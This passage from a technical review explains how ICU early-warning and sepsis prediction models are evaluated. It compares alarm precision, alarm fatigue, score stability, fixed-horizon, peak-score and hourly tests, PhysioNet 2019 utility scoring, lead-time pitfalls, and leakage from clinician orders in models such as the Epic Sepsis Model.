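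The septic shock system Kim and colleagues built from their best combinations shows how much recall can depend on last-minute alarms. It made hourly predictions for MIMIC-IV patients with sepsis and caught 94% of shocks, counting alarms from eight hours before onset up to onset. It raised four false alarms for every correct one. Recall fell to 82% when the alarm had to come at least one hour before onset, and to 75% at two hours. For 49% of shocks, an alarm came before staff started giving vasopressors and fluids together.

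About 52% of the patients who never went into shock had at least one alarm. Kim and colleagues found that 95% of false alarms came within three hours of vasopressors, fluids or mechanical ventilation, and suggested that treatment may have prevented many of the predicted shocks. That is possible, but these treatments are so common in septic ICU patients that many alarms would fall within three hours of one by chance.

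### The price of fewer false alarms

A hospital that finds a precision of 20% or 30% too low can raise the threshold. Yèche and colleagues measured the effect for death within 24 hours in MIMIC-III, which their benchmark calls decompensation. Each cell gives the event recall and the mean lead time:

| | 60% alarm precision | 70% alarm precision | 80% alarm precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (baseline) | 66.7%, 6.2 h | 60.9%, 4.9 h | 52.4%, 3.4 h |
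| With label smoothing | 68.1%, 6.5 h | 62.4%, 5.2 h | 54.8%, 3.7 h |
| Survival model, smoothed event times | 68.8%, 6.4 h | 64.1%, 5.2 h | 58.5%, 4.0 h |
| Same model, imminent events first | 70.3%, 6.6 h | 64.6%, 5.1 h | 59.9%, 4.0 h |

Moving the baseline from 60% to 80% precision halves the share of alarms that are false, from 40% to 20%. But the system then misses another 14 of every 100 deaths, and it gives an average of 2.8 hours less warning for those it still catches. The shorter warning would be expected if scores rise as death approaches, because a higher threshold would then delay the first alarm.

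At 80% precision, the full method detected 7.5 percentage points more events than the baseline. Most of this gain came from survival training. Prioritizing imminent events added 1.4 points at 80% precision, 0.5 at 70% and 1.5 at 60%. It barely reduced lead time, so it is worth trying with a model that already estimates risk at several horizons, but the gain hardly justifies building such a model.

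The area under the curve of alarm precision against event recall summarises performance across all thresholds. Priority increased this area by 0.020 for circulatory failure, 0.019 for the start of ventilation and 0.004 for death. Label smoothing had a much larger effect on circulatory failure, raising the area from 0.660 to 0.764, although it had added only 0.015 to the hourly AUPRC. A change that barely improves hourly scores can therefore improve alarms substantially.

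### Alarm load and alarm fatigue

Precision alone doesn't tell a unit how often it will be interrupted. Do and colleagues calculated alarm rates for a sepsis model trained on MIMIC-IV, with a six-hour horizon and a threshold set for 80% sensitivity. The table converts their rates for patients who never developed sepsis into daily totals for a 24-bed unit:

| | MIMIC-IV | Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per patient-hour, threshold only | 0.25 | 0.55 |
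| Alarms per day in 24 beds | 144 | 317 |
| Alarms per patient-hour, 4-hour silencing | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Alarms per day in 24 beds | 35 | 81 |

All of these alarms are false. In Berlin, where the model also ranked patients much less accurately, staff would get a false alarm every four and a half minutes without silencing and every 18 minutes with it. Septic patients there triggered 0.18 alarms an hour after silencing, not much more than the 0.14 for patients without sepsis, so staff could infer little from an alarm about whether a patient had sepsis.

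The 80% appears to refer to positive hours, not patients. Because one alarm is enough to catch an event, the share of septic patients with at least one alarm was probably higher, and a unit aiming to catch 80% of patients could raise the threshold and receive fewer alarms. Silencing alarms lowers sensitivity, but Do and colleagues report only the alarm rates after silencing, so it is unclear how much sensitivity was lost in reducing the alarms from 317 to 81.

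*Alarm fatigue* develops when staff hear so many false alarms that they respond late, switch alarms off or fail to recognise the real ones. Bedside monitors already cause it, because they sound whenever a single measurement crosses a fixed limit. *SigmaMedStat* (Ramachandran, 2026) cites earlier studies that counted about 350 monitor alarms per patient per day and judged 72% to 99% of alarms clinically irrelevant. At that rate, staff on a 24-bed unit would hear 8,400 alarms a day. Another 81 false sepsis alarms would add only about 1%, but each could take longer to check. A nurse can often dismiss an alarm from a loose sensor at a glance, whereas a sepsis alarm calls for a look at the chart and perhaps a blood test. If each took ten minutes, the 81 false alarms would take 13.5 hours of staff time a day.

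Silencing reduces the interruptions, but it can hide a real deterioration. At 0.14 alarms an hour with four hours of silence after each, alarms for the average Berlin patient without sepsis would be silenced about 56% of the time. If such a patient began to deteriorate, the next alarm could come up to four hours late. A fixed period is also the same for a patient whose risk is high but steady as for one who is rapidly getting worse.

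In *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that raised an alert at every hourly check where a patient met a criterion for organ dysfunction, such as a two-point rise in SOFA. The rule caught 84.6% of events but raised 45.3 alerts for each event it caught. Silencing each criterion for 12 hours after it triggered an alert reduced this to 5.9 alerts per event caught, but the share of events caught fell to 69.7%.

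### Scores that swing without new evidence

A policy also works badly if the score is erratic. A score that moves from 0.45 to 0.55 and back can trigger an alarm when nothing has happened to the patient, and staff who see this often will stop trusting the score. AUROC and AUPRC don't penalise these swings directly because they don't measure how a patient's score changes over time.

CAREBench, the benchmark in *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data*, measures them in two ways. Its stability score is the average rate at which the risk score changes over short intervals:

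*L* = average of |*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t*′)| ÷ |*t* − *t*′|, over pairs of times at most 10 minutes apart

where *f*(*t*) is the risk score at time *t*. Lower values mean steadier scores. The *flip count* is the number of times the score crosses the alarm threshold, set at 0.5, in either direction.

Suppose a patient's scores at five-minute intervals are 0.40, 0.55 and 0.42. The three pairs change by 0.030, 0.026 and 0.002 per minute, so *L*, their average, is 0.019, and there are two flips. A second patient, whose scores rise steadily from 0.40 through 0.475 to 0.55, has an *L* of 0.015 and one flip. The two values of *L* are close, although the second patient may really be deteriorating and the first may not. The benchmark paper acknowledges that the measure ignores real changes in the patient's condition. A model that always gave every patient the same score would have a perfect *L*, so stability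 is worth comparing only between accurate models.

The benchmark has six tasks, one of which uses ICU stays: predicting death within 12 hours. The results for four of its models on that task were:

| | AUROC | AUPRC | Stability (*L*) | Flips per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 0.812 | 0.328 | 0.010 | 0.71 |
| Mamba (sequence model) | 0.787 | 0.431 | 0.028 | 1.29 |
| GPT-2, trained on patient records | 0.760 | 0.380 | 0.032 | 2.79 |
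| Qwen3-32B, no task-specific training | 0.861 | 0.585 | 0.304 | 1.69 |

Qwen3-32B, a general language model, received the record as text, including the latest radiology report if there was one, and gave a risk between 0 and 1. It was the most accurate model at predicting death, but its scores were over nine times as unstable as those of any other model. It was also the least stable model on the other five tasks. The size of the gap is uncertain for dangerously high potassium, because the paper gives Qwen3-32B's instability as 10.67 in the main text and 0.28 in the appendix. Even the lower value is more than ten times that of the next least stable model.

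The flip counts are less one-sided. Qwen3-32B had the most flips on four tasks, but GPT-2 had more on the ICU task. A score can swing widely without crossing 0.5, or cross it repeatedly with small movements. For a hospital that uses only the alarms, flips at its own threshold matter more than *L*, but if staff see the score itself, both matter.

Some of the instability probably came from randomness in the model rather than changes in the patients. The researchers ran Qwen3-32B with a setting that makes its choice of words partly random, so the same record could produce different scores on two attempts. Averaging several answers or removing the randomness might make the scores more stable. Qwen3-32B dates from 2025, and its results are weak evidence of how stable newer language models are.

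### An agent that remembers its alerts

A language model that assesses the patient afresh every hour may also repeat an alert that staff have already dealt with. Yang and colleagues built ICUGuardian to avoid this. Their system runs on a newer language model, Qwen3.5, and keeps a structured record of the patient's course, the monitoring plan and every alert so far. Each hour, it works as follows:

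1. One component updates the record with new measurements, trends and treatments.
2. Another compares the record with the plan and proposes alerts, with reasons.
3. A fixed rule blocks an alert for a treatment that the patient is already receiving.
4. The rule also blocks an alert for a problem that is still unresolved, unless new evidence shows that the patient has become worse. If the problem resolves and returns, a new alert can go out.

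This approach silences alarms by problem instead of for a set time, and it includes a form of reset. When Yang and colleagues removed the alert rule, the record updates or the planning step, performance fell on all three of their tasks.

The system was tested on 100 past ICU stays from three American databases, with the records revealed hour by hour. One task was to anticipate the start of vasopressors, mechanical ventilation, continuous dialysis or blood products. The others were to detect organ dysfunction and to detect single measurements that crossed a danger limit. The comparison system used the same language model and could keep notes, but lacked the structured memory and the alert rule.

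| | ICUGuardian: events caught | Alerts per event caught | Comparison: events caught | Alerts per event caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a treatment (61 events) | 78.7% | 5.6 | 41.0% | 35.0 |
| Organ dysfunction (175) | 71.4% | 2.6 | 13.1% | 9.9 |
| Single measurement (206) | 97.6% | 1.2 | 78.2% | 7.3 |

For organ dysfunction, ICUGuardian caught about as many events as the simple rule with 12 hours of silencing, but raised fewer than half as many alerts per event. Without silencing, the simple rule caught more events. For treatments, the best conventional method caught 49.2% of events.

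Only the treatment results measure early warning, because in the other two tasks an alert counted as correct even if it came up to two hours after onset. Of the 271 treatment alerts, 195 (72%) had no matching event, and in 128 of those the patient never received the predicted treatment during the stay. About two-thirds of the 128 coincided with a relevant abnormality, such as low blood pressure, which makes them understandable but doesn't show that treatment was needed. Across all three tasks the system raised at least 2.6 alerts per patient-day, which would be about 62 a day in a 24-bed unit with similar patients.

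Three ICU physicians also judged the timing of 46 alerts. For each alert, they rated both the alert time and the actual start of treatment from 1 to 5, without knowing which was which. They saw only the record up to the time they were rating, with the treatment hidden. The median alert came 4.84 hours before treatment. The physicians found the alert time acceptable in 82.6% of the 138 assessments and gave it an average of 3.70, compared with 3.49 for the actual start. They preferred the alert time in 30% of assessments and the actual start in 20%. In most of the rest, they found both times acceptable or neither. Ratings were highest for alerts up to six hours ahead. The five alerts more than 12 hours ahead averaged 2.73, below the acceptable level of 3.

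This is better evidence about timing than a match with a label, but the 82.6% does not measure precision, because every alert in the review came from a patient who later received the treatment. The physicians did not rate the 128 alerts that were not followed by the treatment, which are the most likely to cause alarm fatigue.

ICUGuardian missed 13 treatments. In seven of these cases, it had recorded the abnormality but judged that the patient did not yet meet the criteria. One patient received plasma although the system had found no documented bleeding. The rule that silences repeat alerts for the same problem caused one of the 13 misses, so this kind of silencing can hide events too.

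The replay probably made early warning easier than it would be on a ward. In two of the three databases, laboratory results carry the time staff took the sample, so the system could use some results before any clinician could have seen them. The researchers also chose stays of three to ten days and favoured those with events, which raises precision compared with an ordinary mix of patients. The records leave out what staff saw at the bedside but did not write down. Because the stays had already happened, an alert could not prompt a blood test, bring treatment forward or distract a nurse from another patient.

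## Measuring predictions made before the outcome is known

A model that runs every hour produces 72 scores for a patient who stays three days, and most papers reduce the scores of all their patients to a single AUROC. That figure depends on which hours the researchers count, and several choices are defensible. The systematic review *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* did not pool the results of its eight studies, partly because their prediction horizons and metrics differed so much.

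### Three tests of the same scores

Do and colleagues compared three common tests:

- The *fixed-horizon* test takes one score per patient, a set number of hours before onset.
- The *peak-score* test also takes one score per patient, the highest before onset.
- The *every-hour* test, which they call continuous evaluation, takes all scores before onset and compares each with its hourly label.

Patients who never develop sepsis have no onset, so each test needs another end point for them. One option is to follow them until discharge or the study's seven-day limit. The other is *onset matching*, which randomly pairs each patient without sepsis with a septic patient whose hour of onset falls within the length of the non-septic patient's stay. That hour serves as the end point for both. For example, patient A's hour of onset can serve as the end point for patient B, who stays 72 hours.

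Here are some invented scores for the two patients. A's onset is hour 48, when the SOFA score rises.

| Hour | 12 | 24 | 36 | 42 | 45 | 47 | 60 | 66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 | – | – |
| Patient B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.06 |

With a six-hour horizon, A's scores at hours 42, 45 and 47 are positive examples. All the others are negative. If these were the only scores, the tests would give the results below, where AUROC is the share of positive–negative pairs in the right order:

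| | B followed to discharge | B's end point set at hour 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Six hours before the end point | A 0.35, B 0.06: right order | A 0.35, B 0.38: wrong order |
| Peak score | A 0.55, B 0.62: wrong order | A 0.55, B 0.38: right order |
| Every hour | 29 of 33 pairs right (0.88) | 26 of 27 pairs right (0.96) |

Matching turns a success into a failure in the fixed-horizon test and does the reverse in the peak-score test. It improves the model's result in the every-hour test only because it removes B's brief spike at hour 60. In a real dataset, most of the late hours removed are calm and easy to classify, so matching can just as well lower the result.

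### The same model in Boston and Berlin

Do and colleagues trained a temporal convolutional network on MIMIC-IV to predict sepsis within six hours. This type of network slides small filters along the patient's record. They applied it without changes to 40,132 ICU stays in Berlin, of which 4,134 (10.3%) included sepsis.

| | AUROC, MIMIC-IV | Effect of matching | AUROC, Berlin | Effect of matching |
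|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 0.84 | −0.06 | 0.67 | minimal |
| Six hours before the end point | slightly above 0.84 | −0.14 | 0.61 | minimal |
| Peak score | below 0.84 | +0.04 | about 0.67 | +0.08 |

The model's score in the every-hour test was 0.17 lower in Berlin than in Boston. Adding onset matching to the fixed-horizon test lowered its score by 0.14 even within Boston. A reader who saw only the two fixed-horizon scores for Boston could easily think they came from different models.

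The choice of test can also change which model performs better. The network beat logistic regression, a much simpler method, in all but one comparison at the six-hour horizon. Logistic regression did better in the fixed-horizon test in Berlin without matching.

The fall in Berlin has several possible causes. The two hospitals treat different patients and order blood tests at different times, and the model's inputs included flags for missing values, which partly reflect a hospital's testing habits. Culture results were also unavailable for the Berlin labels. Do and colleagues can't separate these causes. In their earlier work, similar models scored 0.07 to 0.10 lower when moved from MIMIC-IV to three other databases.

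Shorter horizons made the task easier. At a one-hour horizon, AUROC on MIMIC-IV was 0.92 in the fixed-horizon test and 0.87 in the every-hour test. A paper can therefore report a higher AUROC just by using a shorter horizon, which gives less warning.

### Choosing an hour by its distance from onset

To take A's score six hours before onset, the tester has to know that the onset is at hour 48, which nobody at the bedside knows at hour 42. Staff see a score of 0.35 and have to decide whether it means anything, as they did at hour 41 and will again at hour 43. The fixed-horizon test uses only the score at hour 42, so a model that gave A a score of 0.35 from admission onwards would get the same result. The test therefore can't be used to measure how often the model would have raised a false alarm earlier in A's stay.

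Researchers can still use the test to find out how early signs of sepsis appear, by repeating it at 12, six and three hours before onset. But the result depends heavily on the end point chosen for patients without sepsis. If it is discharge, the test compares people about to become septic with people about to go to an ordinary ward. Do and colleagues found that the model's scores for patients without sepsis fell markedly as discharge approached. With matched end points, the scores stayed closer to those of septic patients. Unmatched testing gave the higher figure on MIMIC-IV most likely because patients are stable in the hours before discharge.

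In Berlin, matching made little difference to the fixed-horizon result at six hours but lowered it at most other horizons. *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models*, a study of general wards, used another end point, a random time during the admission. According to Do and colleagues, the fixed-horizon test gave the highest AUROC in that study. Many papers do not describe how these hours were chosen.

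### Why long stays have high peaks

The peak-score test resembles an alarm that sounds at most once per patient, if the highest score during the stay passes the threshold. But a longer stay gives the score more chances to pass the threshold by accident.

Suppose a patient without sepsis has a 1% chance each hour of a score above the threshold, independently of the other hours. The chance of at least one such score in *n* hours is

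1 − 0.99ⁿ

This chance is 21% for a 24-hour stay, 52% for 72 hours and 82% for seven days. Real scores change slowly, so neighbouring hours are not independent and the chance rises less steeply with length of stay. Septic patients contribute hours only until onset, while patients without sepsis contribute hours until discharge. If the patients without sepsis contribute more hours, their peak scores get closer to those of the septic patients, and AUROC falls. According to Do and colleagues, onset matching is strictly necessary for this test.

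Gadhoumi, Beltran and colleagues (2021), in *Technical considerations for evaluating clinical prediction indices*, show the size of the effect with a simple score. They applied the Modified Early Warning Score, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs and reduced consciousness, to 3,410 ICU patients in San Francisco. The event was a "code blue", an emergency call for cardiac arrest, breathing failure or a similar crisis, and 283 patients had one. These patients had a median of 86 hours in the ICU, compared with 161 hours for the others. The researchers kept the alarm threshold the same and counted in two ways:

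| | Any alarm during the stay | Any alarm in a 12-hour window |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 97% | 87% |
| False positive rate | 77% | 30% |
| Precision | 9% | 23% |

For patients who had a code blue, the window was the 12 hours before it. For the others, the researchers drew 1,000 random windows per patient and averaged the results.

Both columns are correct, but they cover different periods. The 30% is the chance of a false alarm in one 12-hour shift. A patient who stays 161 hours goes through more than 13 such shifts, and 77% of patients without a code blue had at least one false alarm before they left. Choosing the 12-hour window improved the reported figures but did not reduce the number of alarms staff received.

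### The case for scoring every hour

Do and colleagues prefer the every-hour test without matching because it is closest to how a hospital would use the model. The software runs from admission to discharge, so the test should include all those hours, even the easy ones. Researchers can choose which scores to count without knowing when sepsis began. The test's precision is the share of alerts followed by sepsis within six hours, which is what a nurse would want to know when an alert sounds. In the peak-score test, precision is calculated per patient instead of per alert, and Do and colleagues warn that choosing a model by it can lead a hospital to expect too much. With the every-hour test, researchers can also relabel the same scores for other horizons without retraining the model.

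For these reasons, the every-hour test is the best default of the three, but it can still mislead. On MIMIC-IV, matching lowered the AUROC by 0.06, so part of the model's success came from giving low scores to patients who were nearly ready to leave. Counting those hours is fair because the hospital will run the model then. But staff need little help with those patients, and the result is less informative about the patients staff worry about.

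An hourly AUROC also doesn't measure how many patients the model catches. A model that flags half of all positive hours may flag every positive hour for half the septic patients and none for the rest, or three of the six positive hours for every septic patient. Event recall, the share of septic patients who get at least one warning, is 50% in the first case and 100% in the second, but the AUROC can be the same in both.

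A high AUROC may also have little to do with timing. As a check, Do and colleagues extended the prediction horizon to 100 hours, which is too early to expect specific signs of sepsis. AUROC fell towards 0.5, the level of random guessing, on the Berlin data but stayed well above it on MIMIC-IV, which comes from a Boston hospital. The MIMIC-IV model had probably learned in part to recognise patients who were generally sicker, or patterns in how the hospital delivered care. Such a model can score a patient who will become septic above one who won't throughout their stays, without indicating when the sepsis will begin.

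Researchers can count alerts instead of hours, but then they have to decide how to count repeated alerts. Yang and colleagues matched each organ-dysfunction event to the one alert closest in time, so if two alerts for the same problem preceded an event, one of them counted as false. For the start of treatments, they first merged alerts into episodes, so two alerts in one episode counted as a single correct prediction. Precision figures from the two rules are not comparable, even within the same paper.

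AUROCs also do not account for the threshold at which a model raises an alarm. *SepsisLens* (2026), which presents a sepsis model tested on MIMIC-IV, notes that such ranking measures do not determine how many events a model catches or how many false alarms it raises at a given threshold. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026), a study of records from eight New York hospitals, reports that the area under the curve is still the primary measure for prediction algorithms, despite its known limits for early warning.

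### A score that pays for timing

The organisers of the PhysioNet Challenge 2019 wanted a measure that depended on both the threshold and the time of the prediction. Each of the 104 teams had to submit software that output a yes or no prediction for every hour of a patient's stay, using only data up to that hour. Reyna and colleagues assigned each prediction a utility, a number of points that depended on when it was made.

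Let *s* be the number of hours since onset, negative before it. For a patient who develops sepsis, a "yes" is worth

- −0.05 if *s* < −12
- (*s* + 12)/6 if −12 ≤ *s* ≤ −6
- (3 − *s*)/9 if −6 < *s* ≤ 3

and a "no" is worth

- 0 if *s* ≤ −6
- −2(*s* + 6)/9 if −6 < *s* ≤ 3

For a patient who develops sepsis, a "yes" earns points from 12 hours before onset to three hours after it, with a maximum of 1 at six hours before. A "no" carries no penalty until six hours before onset, after which the penalty grows steadily to 2 points. For a patient who never develops sepsis, each "yes" loses 0.05 points and each "no" scores zero. The organisers reason that a missed case can be fatal, while a false alarm wastes attention and antibiotics and reduces trust in the software.

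With patient A's onset at hour 48, some of the values are:

| Hour | 30 | 36 | 39 | 42 | 45 | 48 | 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | −0.05 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| "No" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.67 | −1.33 | −2.00 |

The organisers add up the points for all hours of all patients and rescale the total:

normalised score = (total − total for never saying yes) ÷ (best possible total − total for never saying yes)

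A perfect model scores 1, and a model that never predicts sepsis scores 0. A model can also score below 0.

Suppose an invented model says yes for patient A at hours 30 and 40 and from hour 44 to hour 51, and no at all other hours:

| Hours | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | yes, 18 hours early | −0.05 |
| 40 | yes | 0.67 |
| 43 | no | −0.22 |
| 44 to 51 | yes | 3.11 |
| All others | no, without penalty | 0 |
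| **Total** | | **3.51** |

Never predicting yes would score −10 for this patient, and the best possible predictions would score 7.5, so the normalised score for A alone is (3.51 + 10) ÷ 17.5 = 0.77.

Under the Challenge's own rule, A's onset would be hour 44, when staff ordered the blood cultures. The same answers, counted up to hour 47, would then total −1.49 and score 0.49, so a four-hour difference in onset time changes the result greatly even with graded scoring.

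### What the utility score favours

A hospital might prefer a model that raises one well-timed alarm and then stays quiet, but the Challenge scores the model's prediction for every hour. If a model's prediction for patient A is positive at hour 42, the ideal moment, and negative at every other hour, it gains 1 point and then loses 10. Its normalised score is 0.06, barely better than never warning at all. The Challenge would therefore have heavily penalised a team that added a silencing period to reduce alarm fatigue.

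False alarms, by contrast, carry a small penalty. Catching patient A perfectly instead of missing the case is worth 17.5 points, which offsets the penalty for 350 hours of false alarms in other patients. A model could make 15 hours of correct positive predictions and 350 hours of false ones, a precision of 4%, and still break even.

Training a model on the Challenge's labels does not quite maximise the score either. Reyna and colleagues shifted the labels in the public training data six hours earlier, so A's label would turn positive at hour 42. A model that reproduced these labels exactly would score 0.86 for A, not 1, because it would miss the points available between hours 37 and 41.

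The organisers set the exact values by judgement to reflect "the broad clinical realities" of sepsis care, and they invite hospitals to substitute their own. Models may rank differently under different values.

### Maximising utility as a weighted error

Hammoud, Ramakrishnan and Henry, in *Early Prediction of Sepsis Using Gradient Boosting Decision Trees*, prove that maximising any score of this kind is the same as minimising a weighted count of errors. For each patient-hour *i*, let

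γᵢ = *U*ᵢ(yes) − *U*ᵢ(no)

If γᵢ is positive, "yes" is the better answer, and if it is negative, "no" is. The better answer earns the larger of the two utilities. The worse answer earns |γᵢ| less. Whatever the model predicts, its total is therefore

total utility = Σᵢ max(*U*ᵢ(yes), *U*ᵢ(no)) − Σᵢ |γᵢ| × [answer *i* is wrong]

where the bracket is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The first sum is the best possible total, which the model can't change. To maximise the utility, the model has to make the second sum as small as possible, and this sum is an ordinary count of errors in which hour *i* has weight |γᵢ|.

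For patient A, the weight is 0.33 − (−1.33) = 1.67 at onset (hour 48), 1.00 at hour 42 and 0.05 at hour 30, so an error at onset counts 33 times as much as one 18 hours earlier.

A training method can't easily minimise a count of errors, because the count jumps when an answer flips and stays flat otherwise. Hammoud and colleagues used cross-entropy with the same weights as an approximation, so the theorem supplies the weights but does not guarantee that the trained model has the highest possible utility. Their boosted decision trees came sixth of 78 teams. According to *Signature Methods in Machine Learning* (2022), the winning team also used the difference between the two utilities to give more weight in training to the hours that affected the score most.

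Under these weights, the threshold with the highest utility led Hammoud and colleagues' model to flag 45% of patients without sepsis at least once. For the septic patients it caught, its score first crossed the threshold a median of 27 hours before onset, long before the rewarded period began. Of 407 septic patients with long enough records, 283 had a higher score 15 hours before onset than at onset, so no threshold could have delayed most of the alarms until shortly before onset.

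The researchers attribute this to the utility function, which penalizes errors at onset so heavily that the model may give many high scores much earlier in exchange for a slightly higher one at the end. The Challenge's penalties would hardly discourage this, since positive predictions from 27 to 13 hours before onset lose only 15 × 0.05 = 0.75 points, about 4% of the 17.5 at stake for the patient. A utility function meant to reward timely warnings can therefore produce a model that warns more than a day ahead, when staff may not be able to do much.

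### What happened at the unseen hospital

The teams received training data from two hospital systems, A and B. The organisers tested the software on other patients from both, and on patients from a third system, C, whose data no team had seen. Reyna and colleagues report that the winning team scored 0.433 at A, 0.434 at B and −0.123 at C. The other four teams in the top five also scored about 0.4 at A and B, but between −0.156 and −0.042 at C. All five did worse at C than a model that never predicted sepsis, which would have scored 0.

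*Stronger Baseline Models* (Wolfrath, Wolfrath et al., 2024) points out that the winner's AUROC in cross-validation on the training data was 0.868, which gave no sign of this. The paper concludes that the models were too complex and overfitted the training data, and that simpler ones would probably have been more consistent. It did not test this, because the data from hospital C never became public. The models also did well on new patients from hospitals A and B, so any overfitting was to those two hospitals rather than to individual patients.

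Missed cases also have negative utilities, but they can't push the normalised score below 0. A model that misses every case scores exactly 0, and from 12 hours before onset to three hours after it, predicting sepsis never scores lower than not predicting it. Only false alarms and very early alarms can take a model below 0, so all five models must have lost more points through these at hospital C than they gained by detecting sepsis.

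The organisers also compared how the entries ranked by AUROC and by utility. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| AUROC with utility, hospital A | 0.791 |
| AUROC with utility, hospital B | 0.839 |
| AUROC with utility, hospital C | 0.054 |
| AUROC at A with AUROC at C | 0.938 |
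| Utility at A with utility at C | −0.033 |

At the familiar hospitals, models with a higher AUROC usually had a higher utility, but at hospital C the two measures were almost unrelated. Reyna and colleagues take this as evidence that traditional measures miss what matters clinically.

The last two rows suggest a narrower explanation. The models that ranked patient-hours best at A also did so at C, but their utilities at the two hospitals were unrelated. Utility depends on the threshold, and each team had to choose its threshold without data from C. If patients without sepsis had higher scores at C, a threshold tuned at A and B would produce many false alarms there, even if the model still ranked patients reasonably well. In that case, a hospital could recover much of the lost utility by resetting the threshold on its own records. The published correlations can't confirm this, since models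 can keep their order while all of them get worse. Either way, a hospital needs to know how a model performs at the threshold it will use, which AUROC doesn't measure.

### Lead time and its ceiling

Lead time measures how early a warning comes, but a worse model can have a longer average lead time because the average leaves out missed events. Suppose one model catches ten events, five of them ten hours ahead and five one hour ahead. Its average lead time is 5.5 hours. Another model catches only the first five, also ten hours ahead, so it averages ten hours. Its average is almost twice as long, although it warns no patient earlier and misses five events.

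The horizon also sets a ceiling: with a 12-hour horizon, no lead time can exceed 12 hours, however early the score first rose.

In *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours*, Gim, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested DeepiCARS, a commercial model that Korean regulators have approved for intensive care, on 30,487 admissions at a hospital that was not involved in its development. Some of the researchers work for the manufacturer. The model gives a score from 0 to 100 whenever staff enter a new measurement. Its AUROC was 0.96. At a threshold of 66, the median lead time was 11.5 hours, and the middle half ranged from 7.6 to 11.8 hours.

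A median so close to the maximum reflects the 12-hour window more than the model. In 58% of admissions with an arrest, the score was already above the threshold when the window opened. It had first crossed the threshold a median of 81 hours before the arrest. A nurse who responded to that first crossing would have found a patient who was very ill but not in immediate danger of arrest.

Lead time can still mislead when it has no upper limit. *Continuous and early prediction of future moderate and severe Acute Kidney Injury* (Alfieri, Ancona and colleagues, 2023) measures it from the first moment the score passes the threshold, however long before the injury that is. For injuries after the first day in the ICU, the median was 14 to 23 hours, depending on the dataset. The abstract reports this as "at least 14 hours", but with a median of 14 hours, about half the warnings were shorter. An early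 crossing could also be a false alarm that happened to precede an unrelated injury days later, and without a horizon, that long gap would make the model appear better.

Sensitivity at different times before the event is more informative than the median lead time. For DeepiCARS at the same threshold, sensitivity was 88.5% for scores in the last three hours before an arrest and 72.8% for scores nine to 12 hours before it. These figures include the arrests that the model missed, so a model can't improve them by detecting only the easy cases. They also show that sensitivity was only moderately lower for the earlier scores, which the median lead time could not show. But they count scores, not patients, and patients who are measured more often contribute more scores.

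High sensitivity nine hours ahead is also easier to achieve if the model gives a patient high scores for days, and the main analysis did not penalise this. For patients who later had an arrest, Gim and colleagues left out all scores from more than 12 hours before it. Precision, the share of scores above the threshold that were correct, was then 32.7%. When the researchers included the earlier hours and counted them as negative, precision fell to 12.6% and AUROC to 0.94. The lower precision is the better guide for a hospital, because staff would see those earlier scores too.

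The choice of event also contributed to the high AUROC. About 77% of the "arrests" were deaths without an attempt at resuscitation, some of which probably followed a decision to withdraw life support. AUROC was 0.98 for these deaths, compared with 0.87 for arrests in which staff attempted resuscitation. The 0.87 is closer to what a unit could expect for the arrests it most wants to prevent.

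## Checking whether the warning comes before staff already suspect

An alarm can be correct and early by every measure described so far, yet give clinicians no new information. In patient A's record, staff order blood cultures at hour 44 and start antibiotics at hour 45, and the SOFA score rises at hour 48. Suppose a model raises its first alarm at hour 46. If the SOFA rise defines onset, the alarm has a lead time of two hours. But it comes two hours after staff suspected an infection and one hour after they began to treat it.

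Their suspicion may even have caused the alarm. As the hourly labels for patient A showed, a model can learn to detect suspicion from the orders in the record. Worried staff also measure vital signs more often, and the model can use that too. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) distinguishes this problem from ordinary data leakage, in which a model uses information that did not yet exist, such as a note written later. The culture order exists at hour 46, so the model may legitimately use it then, but a model that depends on the order can't warn anyone at hour 43.

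Clinicians' actions contain a lot of information about outcomes. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (2021), Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues trained models on 42.9 million admissions using only administrative data and records of what clinicians had initiated. The models predicted in-hospital death from the first day's charges with an AUROC of 0.89, close to that of published models that used the full record.

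### The first Epic Sepsis Model

The best-studied case is the Epic Sepsis Model, which the records company Epic Systems released in 2018 and hundreds of US hospitals adopted. The first version is a logistic regression that scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes, using inputs that include antibiotics. TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics* quotes Karandeep Singh of the University of Michigan as saying that Epic identified septic patients from billing codes and set the onset of sepsis at the time the doctor intervened. The model therefore learned to predict an intervention partly from other interventions.

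Singh and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They found an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its information sheet. At the hospital's threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 septic patients (67%). Of the 843 septic patients it flagged, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 flagged stays.

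Epic replied that the model is meant to find the harder cases, such as those 183, because clinicians already recognise many septic patients without it. The company also objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. Tuning and a higher threshold could reduce false alarms, but changing the threshold would not raise the AUROC.

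### Removing the scores that came after suspicion

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, asked how well the same model worked before staff recognised the sepsis. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, of which 3,766 (4.9%) included sepsis. They counted orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate measurement or a blood culture as signs that staff had recognised it. In 84.8% of the septic stays, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

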